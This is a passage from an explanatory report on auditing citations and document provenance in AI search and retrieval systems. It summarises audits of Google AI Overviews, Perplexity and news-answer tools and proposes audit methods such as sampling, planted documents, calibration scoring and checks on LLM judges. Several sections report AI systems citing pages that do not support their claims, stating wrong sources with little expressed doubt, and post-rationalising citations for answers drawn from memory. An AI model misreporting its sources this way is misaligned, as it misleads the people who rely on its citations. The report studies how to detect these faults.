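Staff time is the larger burden, because someone has to issue keys, cancel stolen ones, sign protocols and investigate failed checks. Murray and Sternfeld worry that institutions already short of staff will depend on vendors whose provenance tools they don't understand.

Provenance records are little help with the many documents that arrive without them. According to *CSI Content Credentials*, US government guidance from January 2025, the standard's success will depend on secure and widespread adoption. Until then, a missing credential is very weak evidence of forgery. If 2% of genuine documents and 1% of forged ones carry a credential, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, which leaves the odds of authenticity almost unchanged. Rejecting every file without a credential would leave the pharmacist's document store almost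 empty.

The custody record for such a file can only begin on the day the file arrives. The system should tell the pharmacist that date, for example by saying, "The hospital has held this file unchanged since 5 March and has no record of it before then." The drug committee's secretary could also compare the scan with the paper original and sign a statement that they match. The statement should carry the date of the comparison, not of the protocol, because it records what the secretary saw that day.

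## What outside audits can test and have found

Auditors of commercial AI search products usually have no records that would let them trace an answer step by step. They ask questions, save the answers and open the cited pages, which is enough to check whether the links work and whether the pages support the claims attached to them.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries with citations that appear above the ordinary search results. Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages it retrieves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches run between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. Of all claims, 11.0% failed this check. No cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited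 page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support in *Does the Citation Matter?* On September 16–18, 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. A small classifier called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated the figure at 56.7%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

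The two audits counted support differently, so their results don't show that AI Overviews got worse between April and September. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages cited for the statement being checked, as a reader who follows a citation would expect. Agnoli and colleagues also used long questions, with a median of 31 words. The subject alone can't explain the gap, since health claims were the best supported in Xu and colleagues' sample, at 94.8%.

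Both results also depend on which pages the auditors could read. Xu and colleagues left out social media and video pages, and calculate that the failure rate could be as low as 5.3% if those pages contained the missing support. Some weather claims failed because the forecast page had changed by the time the software saved it. Agnoli and colleagues set aside 2,618 statements that no readable page supported but an unreadable page might have supported. Counting all of these as unsupported would lower the uncorrected figure from 47.1% to 38.8%, and counting them as supported would raise it to 56.5%.

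The correction for the classifier's mistakes is simple enough for other auditors to use. Two people checked 100 of the statements. HallOumi agreed with them on 76.1% of the statements they judged supported and 90.9% of those they judged unsupported, so it wrongly passed 9.1% of the unsupported ones. If *s* is the true share of supported statements, then

0.471 = 0.761 × *s* + 0.091 × (1 − *s*)

which gives *s* = 0.567. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, mostly because people checked only 100 statements. Having the classifier score another 12,000 would barely narrow it.

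Human reviewers agreed with Grok on 98 of 100 verdicts in Xu and colleagues' audit. That is a better result, but the sample included only 20 verdicts of each type. Grok made one mistake in the 20 verdicts of "clear" support, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25% for that type of verdict, which covers 85% of the claims.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Medical accuracy had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the citations supported the statements, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Post-rationalisation could explain this, because a model that answers from memory would be equally accurate whatever it cited. Outdated web pages could also explain it, and Agnoli and colleagues say they would need to see Gemini's answers to the same questions without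 retrieval to tell which explanation is right.

### Audits of news answers and Perplexity

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center published a test of eight AI search tools in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked it to identify and link to the article each came from. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. This test comes closest to measuring source doubt of the audits described here, because the tools had to identify where a text came from.

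In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests.

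Two audits of Perplexity, an AI search company, appeared on September 2, 2026. According to a detailed summary by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Haus Research asked two Perplexity models 310 factual questions about technology companies and checked 1,826 citations attached to sentences that contained numbers. A citation passed if the cited page contained any one of the numbers in the sentence, and 34.7% failed. Only 1.3% of links were dead, but many of the failures were pages behind a paywall or login, where a subscriber might have found the number. When a claim with several citations needed only one to pass, 14.4% of 872 claims failed.

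The other audit, Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026), examined where the cited pages came from. Trellner asked the same two models for the best products in 380 software categories and collected 7,534 citations. Of these, 181 (2.4%) were to three websites that had generated a total of 215,128 pages recommending software. Trellner suspects that one operator runs all three, because they shared a page template and a pair of name servers, and their blogs promoted one another. Like a historian's test for a common source, this comparison found a connection that checking each citation separately would have missed.

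The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) calls the Haus and Trellner audits of Perplexity independent and says that the three-site network was the third-largest source for Perplexity's recommendations. But Trellner's report ranks an unrelated company's marketing blog third, with 194 citations. The audits' independence is also doubtful. Online commenters pointed out that the two firms' websites have the same layout, and they could not trace the people listed as the firms' leaders. An auditor should therefore hesitate to count the two reports as confirming each other. Their figures may still be right, and anyone can check some of them, since Haus released its data and Trellner named the websites.

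All of these audits would probably pass the pharmacist's bare answer, because the three links work and all three documents give the figure of 40 mg. They would not detect the lost signature page, the probable copying or any post-rationalisation.

### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measuring how easily an outsider could check an AI-written research report. They would have the system record a graph that links each claim to the sources and reasoning steps behind it. Four measures then describe the result:

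- **Provenance coverage** is the number of claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by the number of claims.
- **Provenance soundness** is the number of citations whose source implies the claim, divided by the number of citations.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the number of conflicts between sources that the system reports, divided by the number that exist.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the cited sources.

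In their example, a system answers a question about RAG with three claims based on four sources. If it doesn't record its reasoning steps, it scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency. A version that records its steps and reports the conflicts scores 1 on all three. The example is an illustration, and they did not measure any real system this way.

Contradiction transparency and audit effort are the more useful additions because the audits of live products measured neither. A report could have a sound citation for every sentence and still hide a disagreement between its sources, or take too long for anyone to check.

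The measures leave out the faults in the pharmacist's bare answer, so it would do very well on every measure that applies. Its one claim has a path to three documents that all contain it, so coverage and soundness are both 1. Transparency doesn't apply because the documents don't conflict. An expert could confirm in a minute or two that 40 mg is the figure in the documents.

Copying also distorts the transparency score. Suppose the system also retrieves an official notice that gives 20 mg. Rasheed and colleagues count conflicts by pairs of sources, so the notice's disagreement with the protocol, the newsletter and the AI-written summary counts as three conflicts. An answer that reports only the conflict between the notice and the protocol scores 1/3, although it gives the pharmacist all the information that matters. An auditor should merge known copies before counting conflicts.

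The graph should also be based on records from outside the model. Otherwise, the model could link a figure to the protocol when the figure actually came from its training data.

### Auditing the hospital's system

An audit of the pharmacist's system could combine these measures with tests of the documents' history. It might go as follows:

1. **Sample answers.** The auditor picks answers at random from the log. The hospital first has the log's latest hash timestamped, so that it can't remove awkward answers after learning which ones the auditor wants.
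2. **Match citations to records.** For each citation, the auditor follows the passage back to the stored file and checks the text against the page image. The auditor also asks the issuing office whether the document is genuine and was in force on the day of the answer.
3. **Replay the query.** The auditor runs the same search on the saved index and compares the results with the logged passages. If the search is unstable, several runs show how much it normally varies. The auditor can then change a figure in the passages to see whether the answer follows it.
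4. **Plant documents with known histories.** The auditor adds test documents to a copy of the store, so that no working pharmacist receives a forged dose limit.
5. **Compare stated doubt with the facts.** The auditor asks questions that should retrieve the planted documents, then checks which problems the answers mention.

The planted documents should separate the kinds of doubt that ordinary benchmarks mix together. The hospital's staff should not know which documents they are.

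| Planted document | What a good answer would say |
|---|---|
| Forged memo that gives the right limit | Nothing outside the memo confirms who issued it |
| Genuine newsletter that gives the wrong limit | The protocol gives a different figure |
| Last year's protocol, with this year's also in the store | A newer version replaced it |
| Three reworded copies of one notice | The notice is the only independent source |
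| Current, signed and registered protocol | The limit, with no warning |

The last row matters as much as the others, because a system that warns about everything would do well on the first four rows. The system should get full credit for saying that it could not confirm the forged memo's origin, since it may not be able to detect the forgery from the text alone.

### How many answers to check

Suppose 1% of the system's answers cite a document that was no longer in force. The chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

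1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 answers. If the auditor checks 299 and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. The number hardly depends on whether the hospital has logged 50,000 answers or 5 million. Rarer failures take more work. At a rate of one in a thousand, the auditor would need 2,995 answers.

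These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every failure. If the checking method catches only 80% of them, the rate of detected failures falls to 0.8% and the sample has to grow to 373.

A sample of 299 is better for detecting a problem than for measuring it. If six answers fail, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. A random sample may also contain few of the answers that matter most. If 5% of questions are about dose limits, the sample would include only about 15 answers to them. An auditor worried about doses should draw all 299 answers from those about dose limits.

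The answers also need to be reasonably independent. If 200 of the 299 cite the same protocol, whether that protocol was filed correctly can decide all 200 results. The auditor should report how many answers and how many different documents the sample covers.

### Scoring stated doubt

If the system expresses doubt in words, the auditor can count how often it names the actual fault in a faulty document and how often it raises a false alarm about a sound one. Suppose the auditor plants 60 faulty documents and 140 sound ones. The answers include a caveat about 54 of the faulty documents, but 12 of those caveats name the wrong fault, so the system should get credit for 42 out of 60, or 70%. If it also warns about 7 of the sound documents, its false alarm rate is 5%.

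If the system gives probabilities, the auditor can test their *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. Suppose it states one of three probabilities that each of the 200 documents is genuine and in force:

| Stated probability | Documents | Genuine and in force | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
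| 0.30 | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |

The average gap between the stated probability and the observed share, weighted by the number of documents, is 0.065. But a system could have no gap by assigning 0.70 to every document, because 140 of the 200 are sound, and those probabilities would never help the pharmacist choose between two protocols.

The *Brier score* penalises this lack of discrimination. For each document, the auditor takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the document is sound or 0 if it isn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The system in the table scores 0.167, while one that always stated 0.70 would score 0.21.

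An auditor also has to account for the share of faulty documents, which is 30% in this test but might be only 10% in the hospital's real store. Reweighting the results to a 10% fault rate raises the observed shares to 0.97, 0.85 and 0.68. The system's ratings of 0.95 and 0.70 appeared slightly too high in the test, but in everyday use its ratings would be too low for all three groups. The reweighting assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones, which the auditor can check by comparing them with faults found in the sampled answers.

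### What each level of access allows

An auditor with *public access* sees what any user sees. An auditor with *query access* can also use a test copy of the system, add documents to it and see which passages it retrieves. *Full log access* adds the records of real answers and the saved prompts and indexes.

| Question | Public access | Query access | Full log access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the links work and support the claims? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
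| Did the system retrieve a conflicting passage and leave it out? | No | For test questions | For real answers |
| Does the answer follow the passages or the model's memory? | Rarely | Yes, by changing the passages | Yes, if the auditor can also rerun the model |
| Is the stated source doubt calibrated? | Only for documents with a known history | Yes, with planted documents | Yes, after tracing real documents |
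| What did users actually receive? | No | No | Yes, if the log is complete |

Auditing these systems through public access is difficult. Xu and colleagues had to build software that typed searches into Google like a person, fetched the cited pages and handled changes in the page layout. They call for interfaces designed for audits, or for formal agreements to share data with researchers. Haus could not match sentences to citations for GPT-4.1 with web search, because that system put its sources in a list at the end.

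Cited pages also disappear. Haus found that 25.1% of 1,432 pages cited by one Perplexity model had never been saved in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If one of those pages changes, a later auditor can't establish what it originally contained. Auditors of public products should save each cited page as soon as the answer appears.

Even with full log access, the auditor still has to ask the drug committee whether the pharmacist's scan is genuine.

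### Auditors with something to gain

An outside auditor may depend on the company under audit for fees or access. For example, a hospital that pays for an audit, chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the findings has several ways to get a favourable result. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, even if the hospital pays, and require that the method and the failures be published.

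Academic auditors have their own biases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that evaluator bias is possible in their study, where the first author was one of the two people who checked Grok's verdicts. It would be better to use a checker who didn't know Grok's verdicts and had no stake in the paper. Trellner wrote its 380 categories before seeing any results and left them unchanged, which is another useful practice. Publishing the data also helps, because outsiders can then repeat the analysis whether or not they trust the auditor.

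### Products that change after the audit

An audit describes the system the auditor tested, which may soon change. へクス子 (2026), in *「AIの引用が減った」と慌てる前に。Perplexityは1問10件ちょうどでした*, reports weekly measurements by a Japanese company that makes a tool for counting AI citations. In mid-September 2026, Perplexity returned exactly 20 sources for every question. From October 19 it returned exactly 10, in all 30 answers over six rounds of testing. The company had not changed its software that month and does not know what changed at Perplexity. The sample is tiny, but a change this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

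Total citations by four AI products fell from 314 to 275 over the same period, although the other three products together cited slightly more than before. Someone who saw only the total could have concluded that AI products in general were citing less.

The hospital's audit report should therefore name the versions of the model, index, prompt and search software it covers. The hospital could rerun a fixed set of questions every week and after each update, and call the auditor back if the results change. The auditor should also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, because otherwise a developer could tune the system to the fixed set without improving its other answers.

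### Judges that make the same mistakes

People can't read 98,020 claims, so large audits use a model as the judge. The judge may make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. Suppose the pharmacist's system reads "maximum 40 mg daily" but misses a heading that limits the dose to certain patients. A judge from the same model family might miss the heading too and mark the citation as supported.

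A correction like Agnoli and colleagues' can fail when the judge shares the audited system's blind spots. Suppose 10% of a system's citations are unsupported. The judge caught 90% of unsupported citations in an earlier test on other systems, but it catches only 40% of this system's. With no false alarms, the measured failure rate would be 4%. Correcting with the 90% figure would raise it only to about 4.4%, less than half the true rate.

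The auditor therefore has to measure the judge's mistakes on answers from the system under audit, as both studies of AI Overviews did. People need to check some of the citations the judge passed, because the judge will miss errors it shares with the system. A judge from a different company may help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can still share errors.

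Some checks don't need a model as the judge. Ordinary software can test whether a page contains the number 40, although it can't tell what the number refers to. An auditor who plants documents already knows which memo is forged and which protocol is out of date, so the only check left is whether each answer mentioned the problem. A person can check 200 answers in a day or two.
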